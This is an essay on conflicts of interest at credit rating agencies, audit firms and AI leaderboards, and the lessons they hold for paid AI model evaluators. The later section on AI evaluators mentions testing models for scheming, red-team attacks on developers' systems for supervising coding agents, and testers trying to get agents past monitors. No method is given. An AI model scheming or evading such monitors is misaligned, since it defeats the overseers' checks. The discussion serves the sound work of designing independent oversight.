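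The SEC's *In the Matter of Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC* (2020) describes how analysts sought business without discussing fees. The head of business development for these securities told them to find potential clients, arrange marketing calls, offer preliminary ratings and keep following up. When one company stopped answering, an analyst published a commentary that named it and said Morningstar would rate its bonds higher than other agencies did. He sent the company the commentary the same day and asked for another meeting. The company eventually hired Morningstar.

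The evidence circulated openly inside the firm. The head of business development kept a spreadsheet of potential clients that named analysts as the "lead" for more than 45 of them, and regularly sent analysts copies. Analysts also boasted of their sales work in self-evaluations, and senior managers received regular reports on it. The SEC's order does not explain how the case came to light. An inspector could probably have found the problem by comparing the names in the spreadsheet with those of the people who worked on each rating.

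The selling at Morningstar ran from mid-2015 to September 2016, according to the SEC (2020), but the $3.5 million penalty came only in May 2020. The case was the first under the new rule, as the law firm King & Spalding noted. Morningstar settled without admitting or denying the findings and withdrew the ratings concerned. Carrier Management (2013) reported that SEC examiners had already found four of the smaller agencies, which they did not name, failing to separate analysis from business.

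### The owner on the rating committee

Egan-Jones had a better policy than Morningstar. It barred analysts from all sales work and required a committee to approve every rating. But Sean Egan founded the firm, owned all of it and led its ratings group. The SEC's *In the Matter of Egan-Jones Ratings Company and Sean Egan* (2022) describes how he got around both safeguards in the summer of 2019.

A client angry about a late rating threatened on 31 July to take its business elsewhere. Egan phoned the client, promised the rating that day and said it would get a new relationship manager. He then joined the committee that would vote on the rating. The other voting member, a senior analyst, abstained because the firm lacked information she considered essential. Within the hour, another analyst had replaced her, Egan had become chair, and the two had approved a rating of BBB+.

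The client objected and wanted a higher rating. The firm's policy was to ask for written support for such objections, but it did not ask and the client sent none. Egan told the analyst who had proposed the rating to develop a new rating tool. The analyst still recommended BBB+, but on 12 August a third committee, made up of Egan and someone new to the case, used the tool to raise the rating one notch to A-. The firm's compliance officer learned about the changes in committee membership more than a month later, and worried that people might accuse the firm of "shuffling people around for a higher rating".

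The firm paid a $1.7 million penalty and about $147,000 in repaid gains and interest, and Egan paid $300,000. These sums also covered other violations. The firm had to ban Egan from taking any part in its ratings, and the ban continues even if someone else buys the firm. Again, the order does not say how the SEC found out.

A committee vote gives little protection if the person with the conflict can sit on the committee or influence who else does. An evaluator could have its compliance staff choose the reviewers before testing starts, and require the staff's written approval for any later change. This would still be hard to enforce against a sole owner, who can also replace the compliance staff.

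### The 10% limit

Separating staff does not help when the whole firm depends on one client. A companion rule from 2007 therefore bars an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the last financial year. This includes revenue from everything the client buys, not only ratings.

Egan-Jones broke this rule as well. By August 2017 its own forecasts warned that one client might pass 10%, but it kept working for the client, whose share reached 13.9% by the end of the year. The firm then recorded $538,000, exactly the excess over 10%, as money it might have to refund. The SEC found no proper basis for that entry. The numbers give an idea of the stakes:

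538,000 ÷ (0.139 − 0.10) ≈ $13.8 million in total revenue

The client was therefore worth about $1.9 million a year. Egan-Jones issued at least 39 new ratings for it in the first five months of 2018. The settlement required the firm to report every quarter on any client above 8%, a useful early warning for other organizations to copy.

In late 2025 Egan-Jones asked for an exemption because it expected an insurance company to pass the limit. The SEC (2026) refused in March. It had exempted Morningstar and another agency, Kroll, to increase competition when they were entering a market with few possible clients, but Egan-Jones already had a varied business. The SEC also noted that the firm usually gives these ratings only to the client, so outsiders cannot point out a suspicious one. The same concern would apply to an AI evaluator that writes private reports for its largest customer.

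An evaluator of frontier models would struggle to meet such a limit if developers paid for its work. A firm funded entirely by fees needs at least eleven clients to keep each one below 10% of its income, and there are not that many leading developers. If four developers paid it equal amounts, their fees together would have to stay below 40% of its income, so it would have to find most of its money elsewhere.

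Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that SEC lawyers were looking into whether Egan-Jones and some of its executives had exerted improper commercial influence on its ratings. Michael Brawer, the firm's former chief risk officer, alleges that analysts were pressured to alter ratings to win clients and that the firm fired him for trying to raise concerns with regulators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Whistleblower Builds Private-Credit Rater of His Own* (2025). The firm denies his allegations.

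A rule about sales contact doesn't reduce analysts' workload, and a busy analyst has little time to argue with a client. Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026) reports that the firm rated more than 3,000 private credit deals in 2025 with about 20 analysts. That is about 150 deals per analyst, or three a week. The firm defends its resources, and some of these deals may have been simple. In August 2026 the SEC declined the firm's application to rate two more classes of debt, and Egan-Jones responded by setting out how it still hoped to register for them.

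European regulators are at an earlier stage. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, asked in April 2026 for evidence on how agencies produce and control private ratings, according to MLex's *Comments on private credit ratings sought by EU financial markets watchdog* (2026). In the US, enforcement actions of all kinds by the SEC fell 22% in its 2026 financial year, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*, although the SEC says such counts are an incomplete measure of its work.

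### S&P's supervised emails

S&P had separate commercial and analytical staff, and compliance officers "chaperoned" certain contacts between them by reading emails before passing them on and listening to calls. The SEC's *In the Matter of S&P Global Ratings* (2022) shows how commercial pressure still reached the analysts in August 2017.

An issuer had hired S&P to rate bonds backed by large home loans. It was S&P's first such deal in more than two years, and a commercial employee called it a "big win". The safest bonds in such a deal need a minimum cushion against losses to get AAA, the top grade. S&P's analysts first told the issuer that 0.60% would be enough, and the deal provided 0.65%. On 4 August they discovered that their criteria required 0.75%.

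The issuer was already selling the bonds, and said buyers had taken 92% of them. It threatened to drop S&P from the deal and stop using it for mortgage bonds. Over the next five days the commercial staff sent the analysts many emails and meeting requests and held several calls with them, all chaperoned. One email warned that the outcome had "major ramifications" for S&P's entry into this market. A compliance officer deleted the sentence, but a colleague then sent the analysts the full version. The same thing happened with another email five days later.

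The analysts found the missing 0.10% in a feature of the deal that would change the order of payments if the economy got bad enough. To rely on it, they had to assume that a modest downturn would occur within 15 years, although S&P's official forecasts looked only three to five years ahead. An internal review group disagreed with how the analysts had used their judgement but concluded that they had not misapplied the criteria. S&P added new members to the final committee, which heard both sides and unanimously approved the AAA rating.

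So the rating may have been defensible, but the SEC still found a violation because the number, urgency and content of the messages had made the commercial staff participants in the rating. S&P paid $2.5 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to withdraw the ratings. Of the three cases, this is the only one in which the order explains how the SEC found out. S&P investigated the episode itself and reported it.

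S&P also changed its policy so that, from the start of work on a new rating until its release, commercial staff may discuss it only with certain senior analytical managers, and only with a chaperone. This is stricter than the 2003 settlement with the investment banks, which allowed supervised contact. A chaperone can delete a sentence from an email, but the analysts will still notice that their sales colleagues keep asking about the same deal. An AI evaluator would do better to copy S&P's later policy and keep whoever negotiates with a developer away from the testers while they are testing its model.

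Even that would not have kept all the pressure from S&P's analysts, because the issuer threatened to sue S&P while on a call with them. Assessors usually need to talk to the company they are assessing, and the company can use those conversations to make threats. The evaluator could record such calls and let testers refer any commercial remark to someone else, but the testers will still have heard it.

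### Better ratings for bigger clients

Statistical studies suggest that agencies also favour valuable clients in less dramatic cases than these. In *Structured Debt Ratings* (2015), Efing and Hau tested whether agencies gave better ratings to asset-backed and mortgage-backed securities when the issuer brought them more business. Issuers divide each deal into slices that carry different levels of risk and are rated separately, so the researchers combined these ratings into one score for the whole deal. They allowed for many measures of the deal's risk and for lasting differences between issuers.

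The favouritism was larger for very complex deals and for deals from the credit boom. Complex deals leave more room for judgement, so an analyst can be generous without obviously breaking the criteria. The argument over S&P's missing 0.10% was about this kind of judgement.

Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, used data from India, where agencies disclose what issuers pay them for services other than ratings. Agencies that sold an issuer such services rated it higher than agencies that did not. Issuers that bought these services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, the opposite of what one would expect if the agencies had rated them higher because the extra work revealed something good about them. Both effects grew with the amount paid.

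Neither study tests the 2014 rule. The deals Efing and Hau studied came before it, and the agencies Baghai and Becker studied worked under Indian law. The rule may have reduced the problem in the US but is unlikely to have removed it, because analysts can identify large clients without help from sales staff. The issuer's name is on every deal, so an analyst who has worked on an issuer's last ten deals knows that it is a good customer. This is a reason to limit how much any one client can pay, as well as contact between analysts and sales staff.

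### Leaderboards that sell to the companies they rank

A leaderboard ranks AI models, and developers advertise a high place on it. One of the best known is LMArena, which began as a university research project called Chatbot Arena. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from many such votes.

The public votes on LMArena, so its staff cannot directly give a customer a better score. But the staff decide which unreleased models to test, how often each model appears, and when to remove one. Like a rating agency's criteria, these decisions can affect many scores without anyone discussing a particular model.

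*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, argued that such decisions had favoured a few large developers, who could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Closed-weight models also appeared more often and were less likely to disappear from the site. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Developers can use such data to train models that please the site's voters. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models LMArena ranks, so they had a commercial interest too.

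A developer that tests many versions and picks the best result will, on average, get a higher score than one that tests a single version, even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions each get a score that differs from their true quality by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high.

LMArena replied that any developer could submit unreleased models, and that some had chosen to submit more than others. It disputed some of the paper's figures, and said that the advantage from picking the best result was small and faded as new votes came in after release. New votes can correct for a lucky result, as long as they are for the same version. But they don't remove the advantage of what a developer learns about voters' tastes from 27 attempts. And even if a small developer is free to submit 27 versions, it may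 not be able to afford to build them.

The version of a model that is tested also matters. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard, but Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it tightened its own policies.

None of this required developers to pay LMArena, though they have since been able to. LMArena became a company in 2025, raised $100 million from investors that May, and began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September. In January 2026 it announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Its safeguards include anonymous voting and published rules, and it releases some of its voting data so that outsiders can check part of its work. These safeguards protect the vote count better than they protect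 decisions about which models to test and show.

A leaderboard with paying customers could protect those decisions with rules like these. The first three are close to what Singh and colleagues recommended:

| Decision | How a customer could gain | Rule | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tests | It publishes the best of many results | The same maximum for every developer, and no withdrawing of scores | The number of versions tested, shown beside each score |
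| How often a model appears | It collects more data about voters | A formula that staff set in advance and apply to all models | Appearances per model |
| Removing models | An embarrassing result disappears | Fixed criteria for removal | A list of removed models, with dates and reasons |
| Changing the scoring method | The change favours its models | Nobody who sells may propose or approve a change | Old and new rankings, calculated from the same votes |
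| Selling other evaluations | Staff want to keep its business | A limit on each customer's share of revenue | A list of customers and the date each one started paying |

The rule on scoring methods should also cover informal suggestions, such as a salesperson mentioning that a large customer finds the current method unfair. The SEC's examiners found this happening at the rating agencies before the crisis. The leaderboard could instead ask all developers to post such complaints on a public page, where their competitors can answer them.

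## Banning, capping or ring-fencing other services

A leaderboard that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks has to decide what else it may sell them. Audit regulators have dealt with the same question for decades. The US bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. The EU has a similar ban and also caps the fees for services that remain legal. The UK has both, and in 2020 its regulator began getting the four largest firms to ring-fence their audit practices. It is still unclear how much harm the other services do, mainly because companies choose how much to buy from their auditor.

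### Three rules for audit firms

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in late 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following July.

Section 201 of the Act lists eight kinds of service that a firm may not sell to a public company while auditing it: bookkeeping, design of financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management functions, investment services such as broking, and legal or expert services unrelated to the audit. The audit regulator that the Act created can add others. Most of the bans are meant to keep auditors from checking their own work, acting as the client's managers or arguing its case. A firm may still give an audit client tax advice if the client's audit committee,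 the directors who oversee the audit, approves it in advance. It may also sell any of the eight services to companies it doesn't audit, so the Act did not stop audit firms from building large consulting businesses.

The EU's cap comes from a 2014 regulation that took effect in June 2016 and covers mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Once an auditor has sold other services to a client for three years in a row, the next year's fees for such services may not exceed

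0.70 × the average yearly audit fee over those three years

Work that the law requires the auditor to do does not count toward the cap. A cap is easier to enforce than a ban because it doesn't depend on whether a project is classed as "valuation" or "advice". But some risks depend little on the size of the fee. Even a small contract to design a client's accounting controls can leave an auditor checking its own work.

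A ring-fence deals with the influence of consulting inside an audit firm. A firm can obey every ban and cap and still earn most of its profit from consulting for other companies. Consultants may then choose the firm's leaders and set its priorities, and audit partners may get ahead mainly by bringing in consulting work. The UK's competition authority raised this concern in 2019. It wanted the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the "Big Four"), to separate the management, accounts and pay of their audit practices, and to stop sharing profits between audit and their other services.

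### Does consulting harm audits?

Selling other services to an audit client gives the auditor more fees to lose, but it could also improve the audit. Someone who has prepared a company's tax return knows where it earns its profits and which of its estimates are shaky. Both effects may occur at once, in which case a study of fees measures only their net effect.

In early 2001 the SEC began requiring US companies to publish what they paid their auditors. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, used 3,074 of the first disclosures. They looked for companies that had just met or narrowly beaten analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures. They also measured "discretionary accruals", the part of reported profit that comes from accounting estimates and is not explained by a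 statistical model of the company's business. For example, a company that assumes fewer of its customers will default can report a higher profit without receiving more cash.

Companies that spent relatively more on non-audit services did worse on both measures. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged these findings in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* They found that the accruals result depended on the method used to measure accruals, and that fees had no significant link to meeting forecasts.

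DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied a decision that auditors make directly, which is whether to issue a "going concern" opinion. This opinion warns that a company may not survive the next year, and managers hate getting one because it may scare off lenders and suppliers. Of 1,158 companies in financial distress, 96 received the warning for the first time. Auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to give it. The researchers thought that auditors' fear of lawsuits and reputational damage outweighed the fees.

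Both results could be right. An auditor who stays silent about a company that fails six months later is in serious trouble, while one who accepts a slightly optimistic estimate of bad debts will probably face no consequences. If fees influence auditors, the effect should be strongest in small matters of judgement, as with the complex bonds that rating agencies graded too generously.

In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) tested whether the type of service mattered. They compared companies that had to correct ("restate") their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. They did not find significantly more restatements when auditors designed a client's information systems or did its internal audits, even though Congress had just banned both services. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer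 restatements, while those that spent more on unspecified services had more. These links came mainly from larger companies.

Later research found a similar pattern for tax. Seetharaman, Sun and Wang (2011) found that, after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer tax-related restatements. Paterson and Valencia (2011) separated tax work that clients bought every year from one-off projects, and found that the yearly work was associated with fewer restatements and the one-off projects with more. That makes sense if an auditor learns a lot from preparing the same company's return each year and little from selling it a single tax scheme.

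The hope of future work may influence auditors more than current fees do, and a rule based only on last year's fees would miss this pressure. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) found signs of weaker audits before Sarbanes-Oxley among clients that bought more services from their auditor the following year. They did not find the same problem after the law passed.

Habib (2012) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that higher fees for non-audit services were associated with lower-quality accounts overall. But pooling studies does not fix a weakness they share. Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2013) used data from 1978 to 1980, when the SEC briefly required similar disclosures. They found instead that companies that bought other services from their auditors had better accounts, especially if the services concerned information systems.

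These studies share a weakness because companies choose how much consulting to buy, rather than being assigned it at random. A company that has just bought a rival needs consultants and also has to make many new accounting estimates, so its fees and its accruals will both rise even if its auditor is strict. A careful company may buy regular tax advice and also make few mistakes. Researchers can adjust for company size and growth, but not for how far a finance director is willing to bend the rules.

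Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't provide a clean test of the ban, because it also introduced a new regulator, tougher penalties for executives and tests of internal controls at about the same time. The EU cap might provide a better test, since companies just above the 70% limit had to cut their spending on other services and companies just below it did not.

The differences between services are probably the most useful part of this research for someone designing rules for another kind of assessor. They give some support to banning particular services, but less to the idea that selling a client any service besides the assessment corrupts it.

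### Inside the British ring-fence

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published its principles for the ring-fence in July 2020. The firms had until 2024 to comply. The current version, in the FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024), requires each firm to have an audit board with an independent chair and a majority of independent members. At least one of the independent members must not also serve as an independent non-executive for the wider firm.

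The firm's senior partner still appoints the head of audit, but the board can object and can later seek that person's removal. A committee of independent members only oversees audit partners' pay and promotion. Pay should mainly reward good audits, and nobody in the audit practice may earn a bonus for sending business to the consultants. According to the FRC's *Operational separation of audit practices*, the regulator spelled out the ban on sales rewards after reading the firms' first plans. It also barred the audit practice from taking fees for introductions and raised the share of the practice's revenue that must come from audits to at least 75%.

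The audit practice must produce its own profit and loss account and pay market prices for help from the rest of the firm. The competition authority had proposed no profit-sharing, but the FRC asks only that audit partners' total share match what their practice contributes, with "no material, structural cross subsidy". If audits bring in £200 million of a firm's £1 billion profit, audit partners as a group should receive about £200 million. The firm may depart from this in an unusual year, but not persistently.

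Even this softer rule goes further than the 2003 settlement with US investment banks. Under the rule, an audit partner in London should gain little when the consultants have a good year, whereas the settlement let analysts' pay rise and fall with the whole bank's results.

The ring-fence lets information and expertise in. Valuation and tax specialists can sit outside the audit practice and work on audits at an agreed price. According to CPIA's *What is Operational Separation?*, a paper by a British audit research centre, the firms spent most time deciding where these specialists should sit and what to charge for them. The pay rules cover only the audit practice, so they do not apply to a valuation specialist who works mostly for consulting clients.

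### Inspection results before and after

The FRC inspects a selection of audits each year and grades them. The share that were good or needed only limited improvement has risen since the ring-fence began:

| Inspection year | Largest firms inspected | Good or needing limited improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | Seven | 67% |
| 2020/21 | Seven | 71% |
| 2020/21 | Six | 70% |
| 2021/22 | Six | 74% |
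| 2022/23 | Six | 76% |
| 2023/24 | Six | 74% |
| 2024/25 | Six | 86% |
| 2025/26 | Six | 83% |

The Big Four improved more than the table suggests. In 2019/20 Deloitte scored 76%, EY 71%, PwC 65% and KPMG 61%, according to Board Agenda's *FRC scrutiny of audit quality reveals unacceptable level of issues* (2020). The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that all four reached at least 89% for the second year running.

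A single firm's score is not very precise. KPMG's 61% means that 11 of 18 audits passed, and one more pass would have added over five points. But chance is a poor explanation for the four firms' combined results. The figures in the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025) imply that about 73 of their 80 inspected audits passed in 2024/25.

It is much harder to show that the ring-fence caused the improvement. The firms also had to adopt a new standard for managing audit quality, and the FRC changed how it supervised them. They spent more on their own checks, including reviews of audits still in progress. The FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) says that "wider regulatory improvements" underpinned the better results. CPIA likewise says that it is difficult to tell which gains came from the ring-fence, and that the link to quality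 is clearer for the new boards than for the separation of the businesses.

The average fee for auditing a "public interest entity" (mainly a listed company, bank or insurer) also rose, by 27% in 2023 and another 7% in 2024, according to the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments* (2025). Some of the increase will have gone on higher wages, but some could have paid for more hours of work. In 2024 audit income grew faster than other income at seven of the eight largest firms. At EY, audit income rose 14% while other income fell 5%. Audit partners have more influence inside their firm when they bring in a larger share of its income, whether or not the audit practice is ring-fenced.

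The Big Four may also have dropped difficult clients. Their share of public interest audits fell from 78% in 2020 to 60% in 2024. If the companies that left were the riskiest, the scores would have risen without any auditor becoming stricter. Dropping a client is sometimes the right decision, but the company still needs an auditor, and outside the six largest firms only 46% of the audits inspected in 2025/26 passed.

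Changes in how the FRC chose audits also complicate the comparison. The FRC's *Developments in Audit 2020* (2020) warned that its growing focus on higher-risk audits made years hard to compare. In 2025/26 it added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms, but found no significant difference in quality between the two groups.

BDO and Forvis Mazars are the closest comparison to the Big Four among firms that did not have to ring-fence. Forvis Mazars's score rose from 44% to 90% in 2024/25 and then fell somewhat, while BDO stayed far behind, at 50% in both of the last two years. The comparison is limited because the FRC inspected only 10 audits at Forvis Mazars and 14 at BDO in 2024/25, and some firms outside the Big Four have voluntarily adopted parts of the ring-fence. The FRC could have learned more by requiring two of the Big Four to ring-fence a few years before the other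 two.

Inspection grades also mostly measure whether auditors gathered enough evidence and challenged the client's estimates, and cannot show why an auditor failed to do so. They are useful only if firms do not know in advance which audits the inspectors will pick. KPMG's US firm once did know, because it had obtained leaked inspection plans.

Findings on ethics and independence are closer to the purpose of the ring-fence, although they cover many matters besides consulting. In 2025/26, inspectors made such findings in 36% of the inspections that looked at the subject, down from 53% a year earlier.

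The FRC also checks the ring-fence itself. It judged all four firms "broadly compliant" for their 2024 financial years and "materially compliant" for 2025. An investor can't learn from either phrase where a firm fell short. For 2025 the FRC fully reviewed only two firms and accepted signed statements from the other two, under a trial in which the firms take turns being fully reviewed.

The firms and their independent directors told CPIA that the ring-fence had helped change the culture of the audit practices. They would probably say so anyway, but some of the directors also warned against overstating their own influence, which makes their account more believable.

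### Full splits that did not happen

In 2022 the UK government said it would give a new audit regulator the power to impose the ring-fence, and a reserve power to make firms separate their audit business completely from their other businesses. In January 2026 it dropped the planned legislation. The minister responsible, McDougall (2026), explained to a parliamentary committee that the government wanted to reduce burdens on business and had little parliamentary time. He also said that major reform had become less pressing because audits had improved so much since the collapse of the contractor Carillion in 2018.

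The ring-fence therefore still depends on the firms' agreement. They accepted it when a forced split seemed possible, and that threat may partly explain why they took it seriously. The FRC can still publish a critical assessment of a firm, and it controls which firms may audit public interest entities. But barring a Big Four firm from those audits would leave large companies with even fewer auditors to choose from.

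In 2022, EY's global leaders proposed turning most of its consulting business into a separate listed company, which could sell to companies that EY audits. They abandoned the plan in April 2023 after the leaders of the US firm refused to go ahead. The main dispute was over how much of the tax practice the auditors would keep. Auditors need tax experts to check a client's tax figures, and the consulting business wanted the same people because tax advice is profitable. EY reportedly spent about $600 million on the plan.

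A split may not last, either. Between 2000 and 2002, EY sold its consulting business to Cap Gemini, PwC sold its own to IBM, and KPMG floated its own on the stock market. All three later built new ones. A permanent split would need a rule against re-entering consulting, and even then the auditor would depend on audit fees from the company it judges.

### PwC Australia and the tax secrets

The rules about audit clients would not have prevented the worst recent failure of a barrier at a Big Four firm. Peter Collins, a tax partner at PwC Australia, advised the Australian Treasury on new laws to stop multinationals from shifting profits abroad. He signed confidentiality agreements, then shared the government's plans with colleagues. PwC used this information to approach multinationals, many of them US technology companies, about rearranging their affairs before a new law took effect in January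 2016.

Australia's tax office became suspicious when companies restructured quickly to avoid the law. The Tax Practitioners Board, which registers tax advisers, later banned Collins for two years and found that PwC had lacked adequate arrangements for managing conflicts of interest. The case became public in January 2023. In May, senators released internal emails involving dozens of PwC staff. The firm's chief executive stepped down, and PwC sold its government consulting business to a private equity firm for one Australian dollar.

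The confidentiality agreements barred Collins from sharing the information, but he kept a job where it was valuable, because his colleagues sold advice on the laws he was helping to write. Ring-fencing PwC's auditors would have made no difference, since the conflict was between two kinds of advisory work, one for the Treasury and one for clients. A better barrier would have kept Collins away from clients affected by the law until the government published it, and would have included a list of everyone who had seen the drafts. The Treasury could also have looked for an adviser without such clients, though people with recent experience of tax avoidance mostly work for firms that sell it.

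### Evaluators that sell advice or products

Some AI evaluators have begun to combine similar roles. Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research 2026). It said it would keep evaluating models for leading developers while a separate team built products to make AI agents safer. Venture investors funded the product work. Apollo's first product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write code.

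Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders. The board had three seats at the time, so one director in three was a mission director, and the proportion would be the same with six. Mission directors may put the mission before profit, but the other directors can outvote them. British audit boards, by contrast, have an independent majority and oversee only the audits.

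Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. Under the same policy, Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. These rules remove several sources of pressure, but the published rules do not ban or cap sales of other services to a developer that Apollo evaluates.

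Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes two pilots in 2026 in which Apollo attacked developers' own systems for supervising coding agents. One system was Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether to allow an agent's next action. The other was OpenAI's Codex auto-review, and Apollo is now working with OpenAI to address the weaknesses it found. If Apollo later assesses whether Codex auto-review is safe, it will partly be judging its own work.

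Apollo also sells a monitor for coding agents, so a bad report on a developer's monitor could in principle help its own sales. That incentive opposes the wish to please a client, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. No public evidence shows that either has affected Apollo's findings.

Apollo Research also advises governments, which creates a milder version of PwC's problem. An organization that helps write a rule on monitoring AI agents may learn early what developers will have to buy. It may also sincerely come to believe that the law should require the kind of product it makes. Apollo could keep draft rules away from its product team and tell governments about its product whenever it recommends monitoring.

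Other organizations besides Apollo have mixed roles. *The case for AGI safety products*, a post about Apollo's plans, names Irregular, which offers both evaluations and security products, and the AI Underwriting Company, which writes safety standards and provides insurance. An insurer has an unusual incentive to be strict, at least about harms that its policies cover, because it loses money if it approves a dangerous system and then has to pay a claim. But it also wants to sell policies, and a standard that few companies can meet would bring in few customers.

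Audit history does not show that evaluators should never build products. Building a monitor probably teaches Apollo's testers a lot about how monitors fail, as tax work seems to teach auditors about tax. Product sales could also make an evaluator less dependent on evaluation fees, as long as most buyers are companies it does not evaluate.

### A lab that pays $1.0 million a year

Suppose an AI developer has paid an evaluator $1.0 million for evaluations in each of the last three years, and now wants to buy advice as well. Under the EU's formula the evaluator could sell it

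0.70 × $1.0 million = $0.7 million of advice a year

The evaluator would then receive $1.7 million a year from the developer. To keep that below the 10% limit for credit rating agencies, the evaluator would need total revenue of more than $17 million.

Even under the cap, advice could earn the evaluator more profit than evaluations do. If evaluations earn a margin of 10% and advice earns 40%, the evaluations bring in $100,000 of profit and the advice $280,000, so advice could become the main reason for keeping this client. The two companies could also raise the limit by agreeing on a higher price for evaluations. If evaluations cost $1.5 million a year, the developer could eventually buy $1.05 million of advice. An evaluator that charges nothing for its tests, as METR does, could not sell any advice.

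| Rule | What this developer could buy | Pressure that remains | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nothing on the banned list | The $1.0 million fee, and hope of other work once the evaluations end | Every invoice to the developer and its affiliates |
| 70% cap | Up to $0.7 million a year | Advice may earn more profit than evaluations | Both sets of fees over three years, and any change in prices |
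| Ring-fence | Any amount | Testers know who the big customers are | Separate accounts, pay decisions and board minutes |

Regulators in Europe combine these rules, and an evaluator can do the same. A sensible combination would ban advice on anything the evaluator is likely to test, such as safeguards, monitors and the developer's written safety case. A cap could cover other services, such as general training for staff. The cap should count discounts and free computing as well as cash.

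A full ring-fence suits larger organizations. The Big Four found theirs expensive to set up, and firms told CPIA that smaller firms might not manage it. An evaluator with thirty staff could still keep separate accounts for its products and stop rewarding testers for sales. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors disclose all their financial relationships, which even a tiny organization can do.

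The ban matters most where an evaluator would review its own advice. Suppose its consultants help a developer write instructions for a monitor and choose how suspicious an action must be before the monitor blocks it. Its testers later try to get an agent past that monitor. If they succeed, they have to report that their colleagues' advice failed.

Testers might soften such a report, but even honest ones could miss the problem. The consultants designed the monitor to stop the attacks they could think of, and testers trained in the same office will tend to think of the same attacks. Neither a cap nor a ring-fence solves this, because the advice might have cost only $20,000 and testers paid from a separate budget would still have the same training.

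An evaluator can keep a register of the advice it gives, listing the developer, the system, the date and the people involved, and check it before accepting each test. Another organization should test anything in the register. A time limit alone would be risky. The EU bars auditors from taking on a client if they designed its financial controls in the year before, but an AI developer could use the same monitoring instructions for years. The evaluator should not test the part of the system it advised on until the developer has replaced that part.

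Evaluators still need to be able to make recommendations. Reporting that a monitor misses harmful commands split across two files comes close to telling the developer what to fix. The evaluator can explain how to reproduce the failure, leave the repair to the developer's engineers, and then retest the monitor. The repair may take longer that way, because the people who found the weakness often understand it best. If the weakness is dangerous enough to need fixing at once, the evaluator should help with the repair and let another organization do the retest.

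## Deciding who selects and pays the assessor

An evaluator that sells no advice and keeps its testers away from its negotiators still wants developers to hire it again. Its testers, managers and board all share that interest, so an internal barrier cannot keep it away from the judgement. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1.0 million a year. If a mild report leaves a 90% chance of renewal and a harsh one leaves 50%, an honest report on a bad model costs the evaluator an expected

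(0.90 − 0.50) × $1.0 million = $400,000

in next year's fees. That cost disappears if the developer has no say in who evaluates its next model. Economists have measured what changing the payer does in credit rating, and what taking the choice away from the assessed company does in pollution auditing.

### When S&P began charging issuers

The rating agencies S&P and Moody's once charged investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this difference in timing for a difference-in-differences comparison of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, with Moody's rating of each bond as the benchmark.

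Before the switch, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did, but afterwards the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The higher ratings cut issuers' borrowing costs by roughly 0.10 percentage points, or $51,000 a year for the average bond in 1974 (over $222,000 in 2010 money).

The increase came only from bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more reason to want a better rating. If S&P had become more generous to all issuers in 1974, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

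*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favorable interpretation of the same change. It found that after agencies started charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid. The higher ratings could therefore reflect better information, since an agency with more income can hire more analysts and an issuer that pays may be more forthcoming. But better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, and it is not obvious why it would help mainly the issuers with the most at stake. Strobl and Xia compared issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings of the same companies and found a larger difference where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business to lose, which also fits the less favorable explanation that agencies raise ratings to keep business.

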